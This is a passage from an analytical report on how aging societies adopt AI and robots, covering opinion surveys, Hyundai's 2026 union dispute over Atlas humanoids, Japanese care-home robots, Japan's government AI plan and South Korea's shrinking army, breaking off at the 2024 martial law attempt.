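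The article suggests three causes. The first is a bleak economic outlook. People who expect hard times tend to focus on risks, and surveys of Japanese workers find a lot of anxiety about losing jobs to AI. Japan has had a labor shortage for years, so this anxiety counts against the idea that a shortage makes people relaxed about automation. A general shortage does little to reassure workers whose own jobs are insecure. Research by Masayuki Morikawa, which the article cites, found that younger Japanese workers and those on insecure contracts were the most afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

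Another possible cause is distrust of government and business, the institutions promoting AI. Poushter and colleagues found that 41% of Japanese trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 55% of South Koreans. In Japan, as in 18 other countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. However, trust explains differences between countries less well. Germans were about as concerned as the Japanese, but 70% trusted their country to regulate AI.

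The article's last explanation is that few Japanese people use AI, which makes it seem less useful or more risky, though the article also notes that pessimists may see less reason to try it. Japan's individual usage rate has since more than doubled, according to government white papers, so the next few surveys should help to settle whether low use led to pessimism or pessimism led to low use.

None of the three explanations is about the age of the population, although a shrinking population may contribute to the bleak economic outlook. Public doubt also hasn't restrained the government much. In an April 2023 poll that the article cites, nearly 70% of Japanese wanted AI development to be regulated, but the government has chosen light regulation and public investment, and the ruling party has set out to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country." A government that wants AI to fill labor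 shortages can proceed without public enthusiasm, as long as opposition stays mild.

### Care, medicine and government

General questions about AI in daily life may not show whether people will accept machines in particular roles, which matters most in an aging society. Care is the role researchers have studied most. University College Dublin and Chiba University in Japan surveyed nearly 5,000 older people, caregivers, relatives and robot developers in several countries, and found most of them cautiously open to robots in home care. Their acceptance depended on trust, safety and privacy.

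Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use* reports that in Chiba University's research, people under 65 were the most open to using robots, both for themselves and for their families, although older people are more likely to need care. Those who followed news about robots were also more willing to use them. A 50-year-old who likes the idea of a care robot may be thinking about a parent's needs and the burden on the family, or about a robot that will be much better by the time it is needed, while an 85-year-old has to judge the robots available now.

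The wording of a question can also make acceptance look stronger than it is. *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers*, a Nippon.com article, describes an older survey by a Tokyo care provider in which more than 80% of Japanese respondents viewed robot care positively. But only 13.1% said they would like such care, while 71.2% would accept it if someone recommended it. This willingness to follow a recommendation may matter more to the political argument than enthusiasm does, since it leaves the decision to doctors, care homes and insurers.

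Willingness also depends on what the machine does. In *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026) described hypothetical cooking robots to 4,951 married people. Such robots could free married women to take paid jobs, which would ease the labor shortage. From the answers, the economists estimated that a subsidy covering two-thirds of the price would hardly increase adoption. In the nursing homes that Eggleston and her colleagues studied, however, subsidies for care robots did affect purchases. Nursing homes that can't fill their night shifts have a stronger reason to buy robots than couples who can cook for themselves.

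In medicine, the surveys offer evidence on what people do rather than on what they would accept from a hospital. Older Americans seldom ask chatbots for medical advice, but mostly because they seldom use chatbots at all. Comparing each use with overall chatbot use in Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey gives a different picture:

| | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 23% |
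| Use them for medical advice | 27% | 11% |
| Use them for emotional support | 20% | 2% |
| Chatbot users who ask for medical advice | about 41% | about 48% |
| Chatbot users who seek emotional support | about 30% | about 9% |

Older people who use chatbots ask health questions about as often as young users do, but they are much less likely to seek emotional support. This suggests that older people accept AI more readily as a source of information than as a substitute for human company, although companion robots are meant partly to relieve loneliness. Only a minority of older people use chatbots, and they may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the rest of their generation might behave differently.

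People insist most on human involvement when asked who should be in charge. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about eight in ten Americans, including large majorities of both parties, wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. A similar share wanted it to protect American workers. But AI under human control could still be controlled by very few people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Almost three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many voters, whatever their age, therefore already worry about concentrated control of AI.

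### Experiments on robots, migrants and labor shortages

The best test of Fink's prediction would be to tell a random half of respondents about a labor shortage, then ask everyone whether machines should fill the vacant posts. Most experiments of this kind have asked about migrants instead. In *Countering Public Opposition to Immigration* (Facchini, Margalit and Nakata 2021), participants in Japan read texts in what appeared to be a comprehension exercise. Some texts mentioned problems that immigration could ease, such as growing numbers of older people needing care and worker shortages in certain industries. Reading these made participants more supportive of immigration.

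Other experiments suggest that people consider labor shortages when judging migrants. Respondents in England and Japan accepted low-skill migrants in occupations short of staff at least as readily as high-skill migrants in occupations with little demand for workers. In Italy and Spain, a video about aging and pensions improved attitudes toward migrants, but only among people who did not support populist, anti-immigrant parties. If the same holds for AI, a government that points to a labor shortage will mainly win over people who had no strong objection to AI.

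Outside experiments, shortages have not had the same effect. Stanford FSI, a research institute that runs online polls in Japan, reports that Japanese people are very cautious about accepting foreign workers and have become more so in recent years, which it attributes to political influences. Labor shortages persisted over the same period, and the number of foreign workers reached a record. Unlike participants in an experiment, the public hears about shortages from politicians who disagree over what to do. Opposition to migrants may still encourage AI deployment indirectly, by leaving a government with fewer other ways to fill vacancies.

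There is less research on how people weigh machines against foreign workers. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Borwein and colleagues, who found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers the way offshoring did. This fits the idea that people object more to losing work to foreigners than to machines. But it tells us little about how people view filling vacant jobs, because offshoring moves existing jobs abroad, whereas a migrant or a robot in an aging country may take a job that nobody else wants.

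People react more strongly to AI when it threatens them personally. In research by Anelli and colleagues, also cited by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. Afterward they were more in favor of taxing automation and regulating AI, but not of redistributing income. As a society ages and more people retire, a smaller share of its adults can lose a job to AI. This could weaken resistance even though older people are no fonder of the technology. This is probably the most plausible version of Fink's argument, but the high level of concern among Americans over 65, most of whom don't have jobs, counts against it.

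Most of Arntz and Blesse's respondents saw automation as a major threat to jobs in general, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Arntz and Blesse then gave respondents scientific information about automation's likely effect on employment, which reduced these worries. The information also shifted which policies people wanted, in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand.

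### Concern, use and political action

Older people's low use of AI may reflect a lack of need or knowledge rather than opposition. Japanese non-users of generative AI mostly said that they did not need it or did not know how to use it, according to government figures cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may not mind, or even know, if the pension office uses one to process claims. Conversely, two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, yet that age group is the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

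Few people who are concerned about AI act on their concern. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% of those who had not read any political message wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, which favored promoting AI and automation, protecting workers from them, or both. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did so when given a link at the end of the survey.

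More than half of the people who signed chose the balanced petition, and 36% chose the one for protecting workers. Signing takes only a minute, so the share who would strike or march over AI is presumably lower still. But an unfamiliar petition gives people little reason to act, and turnout might be higher if a union or party led the campaign. Neither major US party has won much confidence on AI. In the poll that Labow reports, 39% of adults trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle it well.

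The experiment also tested the effect of politicians raising the subject. Before answering, some respondents read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic (higher productivity and new jobs), pessimistic (job losses and worse working conditions), or balanced (both). The table shows how each statement changed the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene, compared with people who read no statement.

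| Statement | Change in demand for intervention |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |

The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. With the balanced statement, more people wanted politicians to act, but fewer were willing to press them. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have been slow to campaign on AI, since raising the issue can discourage supporters instead of mobilizing them.

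Governments in aging countries often offer a similarly hopeful message, that AI will keep factories and hospitals running as the workforce shrinks. If this message has the same effect as the statements in the experiment, it could reduce political pressure over AI without making anyone like the technology more. However, the measured effects are small, and the statements did not mention aging. The survey also predates much of the rise in concern among young Americans, who might respond differently today. Opinion surveys will not show whether older people's greater concern has more political influence because they vote in greater numbers.

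## Case reports from factories and care homes in East Asia

Surveys measure attitudes toward machines in general, but resistance usually starts with a particular machine in a particular workplace. A case report describes one such workplace, for example a factory on strike or a care home trying out a robot. It can show why an employer wanted the machine, what went wrong with it, and what workers asked for before they would accept it, but it can't establish an average effect. Reporters cover car factories where workers stop work over robots and pass over those that install robots without a dispute, so a few dramatic cases don't show how common resistance is.

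### Targets, trials and routine use

The governments of South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore share the workforce strategy that Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang describe. Immigration rules and a skills mismatch worsen these countries' labor shortages. More young people have degrees, while farms, factories and service businesses still need staff. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang don't claim that the five follow a single model, and they expect workers to benefit only if governments and firms manage the change deliberately.

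Japan has the boldest target, 10 million AI robots by 2040, when its population should have fallen by almost 11 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). The population decline includes children and retired people, so it doesn't measure missing workers, even though it is close to the robot target. Ten million is more than twice the number of industrial robots operating worldwide in 2024. Whether Japan can reach the target will depend partly on what officials count as an AI robot.

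Current trials are much more modest. At Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya, a wheeled humanoid called D1 has carried dishes on a tray. Carrying dishes could save staff some walking, but it is much simpler than nursing.

Some machines are already in routine use in South Korea, mostly in small shops. South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026) cites an official estimate of 9,000 unstaffed shops at the end of 2024, selling coffee, ramen, flowers and clothes. A payments company estimates that their number quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Lounge X runs eight coffee shops where a robot arm makes the drinks and nobody works on site. Its chief executive says the number of baristas in their early twenties is "drastically declining." Owners of unstaffed shops also mention rising wages and low rates of petty crime. Many of these shops need little more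 than a payment kiosk and honest customers, so their spread is better evidence that owners want to do without staff than that they want AI.

In China it is harder to tell how much of the push for robots comes from labor shortages and how much from industrial policy. The government's 2023 "Robot Plus" plan aimed to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker between 2020 and 2025, and listed elder care among its priority fields. In 2025 two ministries invited companies to test elder care robots in homes and care institutions. Yet the official unemployment rate for 16-to-24-year-olds, excluding students, stayed above 16% throughout the second half of that year. A skills mismatch could explain part of this, since a graduate looking for office work may not want a factory job. But China also wants to export robots, so it would have reason to promote them even if its population were young.

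### Hyundai's plan and the union's reply

In 2026 South Korea's largest carmaker found that the country's factories were not among the easiest places to introduce machines. This runs against Larry Fink's prediction that a shrinking population would make people relaxed about them, since South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, about 0.75 children per woman in 2024.

In January, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced that Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start work at its plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028. Atlas would first sequence parts, which means putting them in the order the assembly line needs them. The robots should be assembling components by 2030 (Axios, *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*, 2026). Hyundai justified the plan by citing the danger and monotony of the work rather than a shortage of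 workers.

Hyundai's union replied on January 22 that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) describes two fears behind the statement. One was that robots would be cheaper than workers. Maintaining a humanoid robot might cost up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year, about a third of Hyundai's average base pay of 40.45 million won. This comparison excludes the robot's purchase price and matters only if the robot, Atlas, can do the job. The other fear was that production would move abroad. Hyundai planned to raise the Georgia plant's annual capacity from under 100,000 vehicles to more than 500,000 by 2028.

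That plant was also far more automated than most. Huxiu's *The First Battle Between Humans and Humanoid Robots Took Place in a Car Factory* (2026) reports that it opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven in a traditional car factory. Korean workers could therefore lose work to robots abroad.

Hyundai then expanded the plan. In May it said it would put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into its own factories and those of its sister company, Kia (Asia Business Daily, *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*). Neither company had set a date for using Atlas in South Korea.

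### From the strike vote to the settlement

Hyundai Motor's union added "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to the agenda of its annual wage talks. It also asked for a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, more than 3 trillion won in total. On June 24, after 11 rounds of talks, members voted to authorize a strike. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% of the union's 39,668 members voted in favor, while *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports just over 86%. The 92% figure is probably the share of votes cast, not of all members.

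In early July, Hyundai and its union agreed to study a fixed monthly salary that would not depend on hours worked, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). Hyundai has paid its production workers by the hour for nearly 60 years, with extra for overtime and night shifts. The agreement bears directly on automation because a robot that takes over part of a shift can reduce overtime pay even if no one loses a job.

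The wider talks failed, and from July 13 to 15 workers on each shift went home two hours early. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, called this a strike against Atlas. According to the human resources news site HRKatha, Hyundai denied this, saying that the union's current demands concerned pay, bonuses and retirement, and that the talks did not cover robots in Korean plants. The company repeated that Atlas would go first to Georgia, in 2028.

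Both accounts are one-sided. The union had formally asked for AI-related job guarantees, and a union negotiator told the *Wall Street Journal* that the robot plan was a sticking point. But unions at Korean carmakers threaten to strike over pay in most years, and this one had a new reason to ask for more because Samsung had just given its chip workers enormous bonuses (Pearl, 2026, *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*). After the dispute, *Hyundai Labor and Management Settle This Year's Wage Talks* (Choi, 2026) listed pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main points of conflict, and did not mention robots. The workers might well have gone on strike in 2026 even without Atlas.

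More short stoppages followed, and on August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then it had struck for 60 hours, which halted production for 120 hours across the two shifts. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026), in the same newspaper, says only that lost sales were more than 1 trillion won.

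The two sides reached a deal on August 25. The table sets its terms against what the union had asked for.

| Union's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 149,600 won more base pay a month | 100,000 won ($72) more |
| Bonus of 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Retirement at 65 if the law changes |
| Fixed monthly salary | Joint study |
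| Regular hiring of production workers | 200 hires in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| No new robots without the union's agreement | Company shares information, and both sides "jointly respond" to change |

Members approved the deal on August 31 by 19,183 votes to 11,914. That was 62% of the votes cast, but less than half of all members.

### Whether the union tried to stop the robots

The January statement reads like a threat to block Atlas altogether, but by the summer the union was asking for something narrower. Huxiu reports that it sought the right to bargain over pay, jobs and transfers and settle them before any robot arrived, not a permanent ban. Pearl goes further and compares the union to an army that negotiates its surrender before the battle.

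That comparison is unfair in one respect. Pearl takes the demand for later retirement as a sign that workers expect robots to shrink the workforce, but a simpler explanation is that many Korean companies make people leave at 60, before they can draw a pension. Workers would want to close that gap even if there were no humanoid robots.

The union wanted compensation and a veto, but it had much success only with compensation. In the settlement, it accepted that physical AI and robotics are essential to Hyundai's survival. In return, Hyundai promised to inform and consult the union, which would not allow it to keep a robot out. Kwon and Hwang (2026), in *Building a Robot Factory, Yet Hiring 500 Production Workers*, describe the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security. However, the settlement sets no limit on speed, so if Hyundai agreed to slow down, it did so informally.

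The 500 workers Hyundai agreed to hire are far fewer than the number expected to retire. Lee Jin-sil's *Hyundai to Hire 500 Production Workers in 2027 and 2028* (2026) gives the union's figure of more than 2,000 retirements a year. Hyundai hired 2,000 production workers between 2023 and 2025 and planned to hire 300 in 2026. Including the 500 in the settlement, it would hire 800 between 2026 and 2028, while more than 6,000 retire. Unless Hyundai rehires some retirees, its production workforce will shrink by over 5,000 in those three years without layoffs. Hyundai has already cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a hostile account from the far left.

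The conditional promise on retirement could matter more than the hiring. If the law changed and everyone stayed until 65, about 2,000 people a year would keep jobs they would otherwise have left. That would protect current union members but do nothing for a 20-year-old who hopes to join the company, and it might make Hyundai less willing to hire one.

### What the dispute shows about resistance in an aging country

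Hyundai's workers worried about machines despite South Korea's low birth rate, probably in part because their jobs were unusually good. A 50-year-old assembly worker at Hyundai could probably find other work in the country, but would struggle to find any that paid as well. The company also hadn't said it couldn't recruit, so the workers had no vacancies to weigh against their fears.

The comparison with Georgia suggests that organization matters more than age. The US population is about as old as South Korea's, yet Hyundai's American workers, who will be the first to share a factory with Atlas, have put up no organized resistance, according to The Investor's *Nonunion workforce and rising employment temper US concerns over 2028 robot rollout*. Unlike Hyundai's Korean workers, they have no union. Their plants have also been adding jobs, while the Korean workers had less reason to expect growth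 at home. One company is too small a sample to prove the point, but if birth rates were decisive, Fink's prediction would suggest more resistance in the US than in South Korea.

A South Korean labor law that took effect in 2026 lets unions bargain over business decisions that could substantially change working conditions, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). A union in another aging country might have the same fears but no legal way to raise them.

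The union had influence because its strikes could cost Hyundai a lot of money. Lost sales of 2.3 trillion won come to about 58 million won per union member, well above a year's average base pay, though Hyundai's loss of profit would be smaller because it didn't have to buy parts for cars it didn't build. The strikes could do this much damage because Hyundai makes roughly half of its vehicles in South Korea and needs people there to build them. Making more cars in Georgia, or having a line that Atlas could keep running, would weaken the next strike.

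Kia's union settled on the same day as Hyundai's, but without striking, and was on course for a sixth year without a strike. *Hyundai and Kia Reach Tentative Wage Deals* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union signed a separate accord under which both sides will try to turn greater competitiveness into secure jobs. The accord sets an aim rather than a guarantee, as does much of what Hyundai's workers got after 60 hours on strike. Kia's managers, though, had just seen how much harm a dispute could do.

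### Care robots in a Japanese nursing home

The evidence of a labor shortage is far stronger for care homes than for car factories. Japan had one applicant for every 4.25 nursing care jobs in December 2024, according to the February 2025 Reuters report *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population*. One might expect short-staffed care workers to welcome any machine that helps.

The anthropologist James Wright tested this idea by spending months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots, and he described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The first, Hug, was a lifting machine meant to protect caregivers' backs. Staff had to wheel it from room to room, it could lift only a few residents comfortably, and using it left caregivers less time with residents. They soon stopped using it.

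Paro, a robot seal with artificial fur, was supposed to calm people with dementia. One resident became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Another kept trying to pull off its fur. Caregivers therefore had to watch the seal as well as the residents. The third robot, Pepper, was a talking humanoid that led exercise sessions. Residents didn't follow it unless a care worker stood beside it and did the exercises too, so the home saved no labor.

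Somebody had to fetch, charge, clean, explain and supervise all three robots. Wright concludes that the robots added to the caregivers' work and changed it, since tending a machine replaced talking with residents.

Wright's account seems to contradict Eggleston and her colleagues, who found that nursing homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff. But those homes also employed more people, as we would expect if robots need tending. The type of device also matters. Wright studied machines that lift, comfort and entertain, while many homes buy sensors, which caregivers don't have to move around.

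Wright cites a 2019 national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, in which only about a tenth had introduced any care robot, despite years of government subsidies. This low take-up suggests that the home he studied was not unusual, though it was only one home and its robots were from the 2010s.

### Newer care technology

According to the Reuters report, the devices in routine use in 2025 were simpler than the robots still being developed. At Zenkoukai, a Tokyo care operator, sensors under the mattresses tracked how residents slept, so staff made fewer rounds at night. A small robot led songs and stretching exercises. Researchers at Waseda University were developing AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid that could roll a person onto their side, as caregivers do when changing diapers or preventing bedsores. Its developers did not expect it to be ready before about 2030, and thought it would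 cost at least 10 million yen at first.

The 2026 dish-carrying trial in Nagoya fits the same pattern, in which machines watch residents, carry things and entertain, while people still do most of the lifting, washing and feeding. Better AI could improve conversation quickly, because a language model converses much better than the scripted Pepper that Wright observed. But it doesn't solve the problem of handling a frail person who may suddenly grab the robot's arm.

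Regulators can let care homes employ fewer staff if they use even modest devices. Since April 2024, Japan's health ministry has allowed certain private care homes to operate with 0.9 care workers for every three residents instead of one, a reduction of a tenth, if they use monitoring technology and meet other conditions. A home that can't fill its posts may need the exemption to stay open, but one that could recruit may use it to save money. Residents and their families may never learn that fewer staff come by at night because of the sensor under the mattress.

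### Migrant care workers as the alternative

Care homes can also recruit abroad. Japan has admitted care workers under trade agreements since 2008, when the first came from Indonesia. The conditions were strict at first, including a national qualifying exam in Japanese for those who wanted to stay. In 2019 Japan created a visa for jobs with severe labor shortages, including nursing care, and in April 2025 it allowed a wider range of foreign workers to care for people in their own homes.

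Reuters counted only about 57,000 foreign workers in Japanese nursing care in 2023, less than 3% of the sector's workforce. The health ministry estimates that Japan will need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Filling that gap would take far more immigration or far more capable care robots.

Taiwan, which is also aging fast, turned to migrant caregivers instead. More than 200,000 migrants, mostly women from Southeast Asia, work there as caregivers, and most live with the families that employ them. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced computer chips, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the choice. A family can hire a live-in caregiver who cooks, lifts, and notices when something is wrong, and no robot on sale does all of that.

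Wright argues that Japanese care homes could end up with both robots and low-paid migrant workers, although governments often present robots as a substitute for immigration. If a machine leads the conversation and the exercises, a care worker needs less Japanese and less training, which makes it easier to hire migrants and to pay them less.

Migrants and robots have different effects on political checks. A migrant caregiver usually can't vote, but she can complain, quit or join a union, and her employer has to take that into account. Her leverage depends on whether she may change employers, as it did for the Black farm workers whom Mississippi landowners tried to keep from leaving. Japan's technical intern program has generally tied migrants to one employer, but the program that will replace it in 2027 is due to let them move after one or two years. A care home that relies on robots rather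 than on migrant workers depends on the company that makes, repairs and updates them.

### Which roles people give up and which they defend

In these cases, people handed work to machines most readily when no current worker would lose a job. Lounge X did not have to dismiss anyone to open a shop without a barista. The young people who might once have taken the job were never hired, so they had no workplace in which to object. Night rounds in a care home are similar, because caregivers dislike them and keep their jobs when a sensor makes some rounds unnecessary.

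Hyundai's workers defended their own jobs, which were well paid and hard to replace, more successfully than the jobs of people who had not yet joined the company. Aging may help an employer most in cutting these future jobs, because a company with 2,000 retirements a year can shrink by hiring fewer replacements. If a company with a young workforce wants to shrink quickly, it has to dismiss people, which gives a union something to fight.

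Caregivers defended direct contact with residents without going on strike, by leaving the lifting robot Hug unused when it got in the way. This kind of refusal works well as long as staff decide which tools to use. It becomes harder once a home has cut staff because it expects the robot to do some of their work.

Control over deployment was the hardest concession to win. Hyundai's union asked for it while the union could still stop half of the company's production, but got only a right to information. By the time Atlas robots are assembling components in 2030, thousands of the members who went on strike in 2026 will have retired, leaving the union with fewer members to back the same demand.

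## Case reports of governments short of officials and soldiers

Hyundai's workers had influence because they could stop production. Officials and soldiers have a different kind of influence, because a government can act only through them. A clerk or police officer who thinks an order is illegal can carry it out slowly, leak it to a newspaper, or refuse. Automating government jobs therefore affects checks on political power more directly than automating a car factory does. Japan and South Korea both expect to run short of people for these jobs and plan to fill part of the gap with AI.

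### Japan's plan to rebuild government work around AI

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, July 2026) lists population decline first among the long-standing problems AI should help solve, ahead of weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. It argues that Japan's labor shortages give the country especially good reason to deploy AI throughout society. It also cites Japan's growing lag behind other countries in AI use and private investment, a reason unrelated to aging.

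The government wants to lead by example, mainly through GENAI, a set of generative AI tools for civil servants. According to the plan, 180,000 government employees are already advancing its use. But *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"* (2026), from the Digital Agency, which runs GENAI, describes a pilot that opened to about 100,000 employees on May 29, with 180,000 as the eventual goal. Neither figure shows how many employees use the tools or what they use them for.

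Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had set the 100,000 target in December 2025. According to the Digital Agency's summary of her instruction, she wanted employees to work more creatively and to show the public the value of trustworthy AI. Staff shortages were more prominent in the government's July 2026 policy guidelines. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reports that the guidelines called for an urgent review of how people work with AI to cope with population decline.

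The plan goes further than chatbots that draft letters but leave officials in place. It calls for government operations and organizations to be "rebuilt on the premise of AI." Ministries are to reconsider how they make decisions as well as how they handle paperwork, and to introduce AI agents, which the plan describes as able to make decisions and carry them out. In October 2026 the Digital Agency added agent tools to GENAI and published standards for their safety.

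The plan says very little about the two parts of government that can use force. One line calls for the Ministry of Defense to make "maximum use of data and AI," and another calls for the National Police Agency to use AI to improve policing. Neither line specifies which tasks AI should do or when a person must approve its decisions.

### What the plan's safeguards would protect

The plan does have general safeguards. It directs ministries to write rules for the use of AI agents, with attention to citizens' rights, transparency and fairness. It also promises more staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, and more places where people harmed by AI can get advice. Many of these safeguards have yet to be developed, so their strength depends on rules that ministries are still writing.

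People are supposed to remain responsible for decisions, but the plan leaves open what that means in practice. It lists three arrangements under discussion:

- **Human in the loop:** a person takes part while the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** a person designs and monitors the process, and the AI carries out the task.
- **Human in the lead:** people use AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions.

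Whether officials approve each decision or only monitor the AI system affects how easily they could refuse an order. Suppose a minister illegally orders the welfare office to stop payments to members of an opposition group. An official who has to sign each cancellation sees the names and can refuse. If she only monitors the system, it may cancel hundreds of payments before she notices a pattern, and she can stop it only if she has the authority to switch it off.

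As another safeguard, the plan says the government should be able to choose among models without depending too heavily on one company or country. The Digital Agency has released GENAI as open-source software, which anyone can inspect and modify, and has begun testing Japanese models on a Japanese cloud service. These measures would make it harder for a foreign AI company to gain power over Japan's government, but would do less to stop a Japanese government from misusing a system it fully controlled.

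### Town halls with fewer staff

Local governments probably have a stronger case for AI than the central ministries. The Phnom Penh Post reports an older estimate by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that Japan will have 10% to 20% fewer municipal employees in 2040 than in 2013. The newspaper suggests that AI could help with residents' inquiries, data from handwritten forms, and the minutes of municipal assemblies. Japan's plan also aims for local government procedures that residents can complete entirely online and that AI helps to automate. Towns can adapt the open-source version of GENAI instead of paying for their own system.

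However, much of the work that governments lack staff for is physical, so a language model can't do it. Furuya, a researcher on Japan's labor market, describes shortages of teachers and of the public servants who maintain roads and water pipes, and says that applications for police jobs are falling rapidly.

Some towns also lack money. The Tokyo Foundation's *Future Local Government Architecture* lists falling tax revenue alongside the shortage of staff. A town that can't afford another clerk has a reason to automate even if plenty of people would take the job, so its use of AI is not necessarily evidence of the labor scarcity described in the first link. Aging contributes to the staff shortage and also reduces revenue, because retired people pay less tax on earnings.

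### South Korea's shrinking army

South Korea requires almost all able-bodied men to serve in the military, typically for 18 months in the army. The size of its armed forces therefore depends on the birth rate about 20 years earlier. Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military, reports that the country had about 560,000 troops in 2019 but only 450,000 by July 2025. Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025) attributes this largely to the falling number of young men. Muzaffar's *South Korean military faces manpower crisis as birthrate plummets* (2025) reports that the Ministry of National Defense considered the force 50,000 troops too small.

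South Korea's force fell to 450,000 troops in 2025, eight years earlier than a government-funded institute had predicted in 2023, according to *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026). The same institute expects fewer than 400,000 troops by 2038 if the system doesn't change. Falling births may not fully explain the decline. A defense official told reporters in August 2026 that earlier reforms had also cut troops too abruptly.

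*Military Manpower From 330,000 to 120,000* (Song, 2026) gives the ministry's figures for men aged 20, the usual age of enlistment. Their number fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022. The ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043, a fall of nearly half in eight years.

The ministry plans to respond with a smaller force that has more machines and more career soldiers. NewsTomato's *Phased Troop Cuts Until 2040* (2026) describes the plan that Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back presented to President Lee Jae Myung in August. In the table, the numbers of conscripts and career soldiers are calculated from the planned percentages, and the last row is the remainder of the total.

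| | 2026 | Plan for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Total defense workforce | 560,000 | 500,000 |
| Active-duty troops | 450,000 | 350,000 |
| Conscripts | 270,000 (60%) | about 130,000 (37%) |
| Career soldiers | 180,000 (40%) | about 220,000 (63%) |
| Civilians and standing reservists | 110,000 | 150,000 |

The military would lose about 140,000 conscripts and gain about 80,000 other people. People would therefore replace more than half of the missing conscripts, although the ministry presents the plan as a shift to an AI-based force.

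Finding those people will be difficult. Lee wants to let young men choose between a short term as a conscript and a longer, better-paid one as a technical specialist. NewsTomato reported that he repeated this promise in his Armed Forces Day speech on October 1. Yi quotes experts who doubt that enough will choose the longer term. The ministry also plans to raise a new sergeant's pay to about 40 million won ($27,000) a year by 2029, so for now scarcity has increased soldiers' leverage.

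### Drones, sensors and AI advisers

The clearest case of machines replacing soldiers is on the border with North Korea, where the ministry wants to cut front-line guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. Soldiers now watch the fence in person. Under the plan, AI would check data from cameras and other sensors for signs of intrusion, and mobile units would respond. Ahn told a Korean newspaper that it was "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with troops, according to Stars and Stripes.

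The ministry also plans to have about 30 times as many drones by 2040, Song reports, though it hasn't said how many it has now. It aims to buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable ones by 2030. Some would scout or carry supplies, and others would attack by crashing into a target.

On October 14, 2026, the army showed how it might use such machines in an exercise described in The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). Drones laid a smoke screen, and unmanned vehicles searched for threats and cleared obstacles before troops moved in. The 85 systems on display included prototypes, and the army has so far formed only test units to work with them.

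South Korea plans to use AI in command as well as combat. *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (Ministry of National Defense, 2025) announced "AI combat staff" to assist commanders and "AI policy staff" to support the defense minister. Ahn justified AI partly by the decline in troop numbers. Human staff officers supply information, but they can also tell a commander that an order is illegal, as some did less than a year before the announcement.

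### The martial law attempt of December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the state. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon's attempt depended partly on keeping lawmakers from voting. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, reports that about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. Thousands of citizens marched to the building, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

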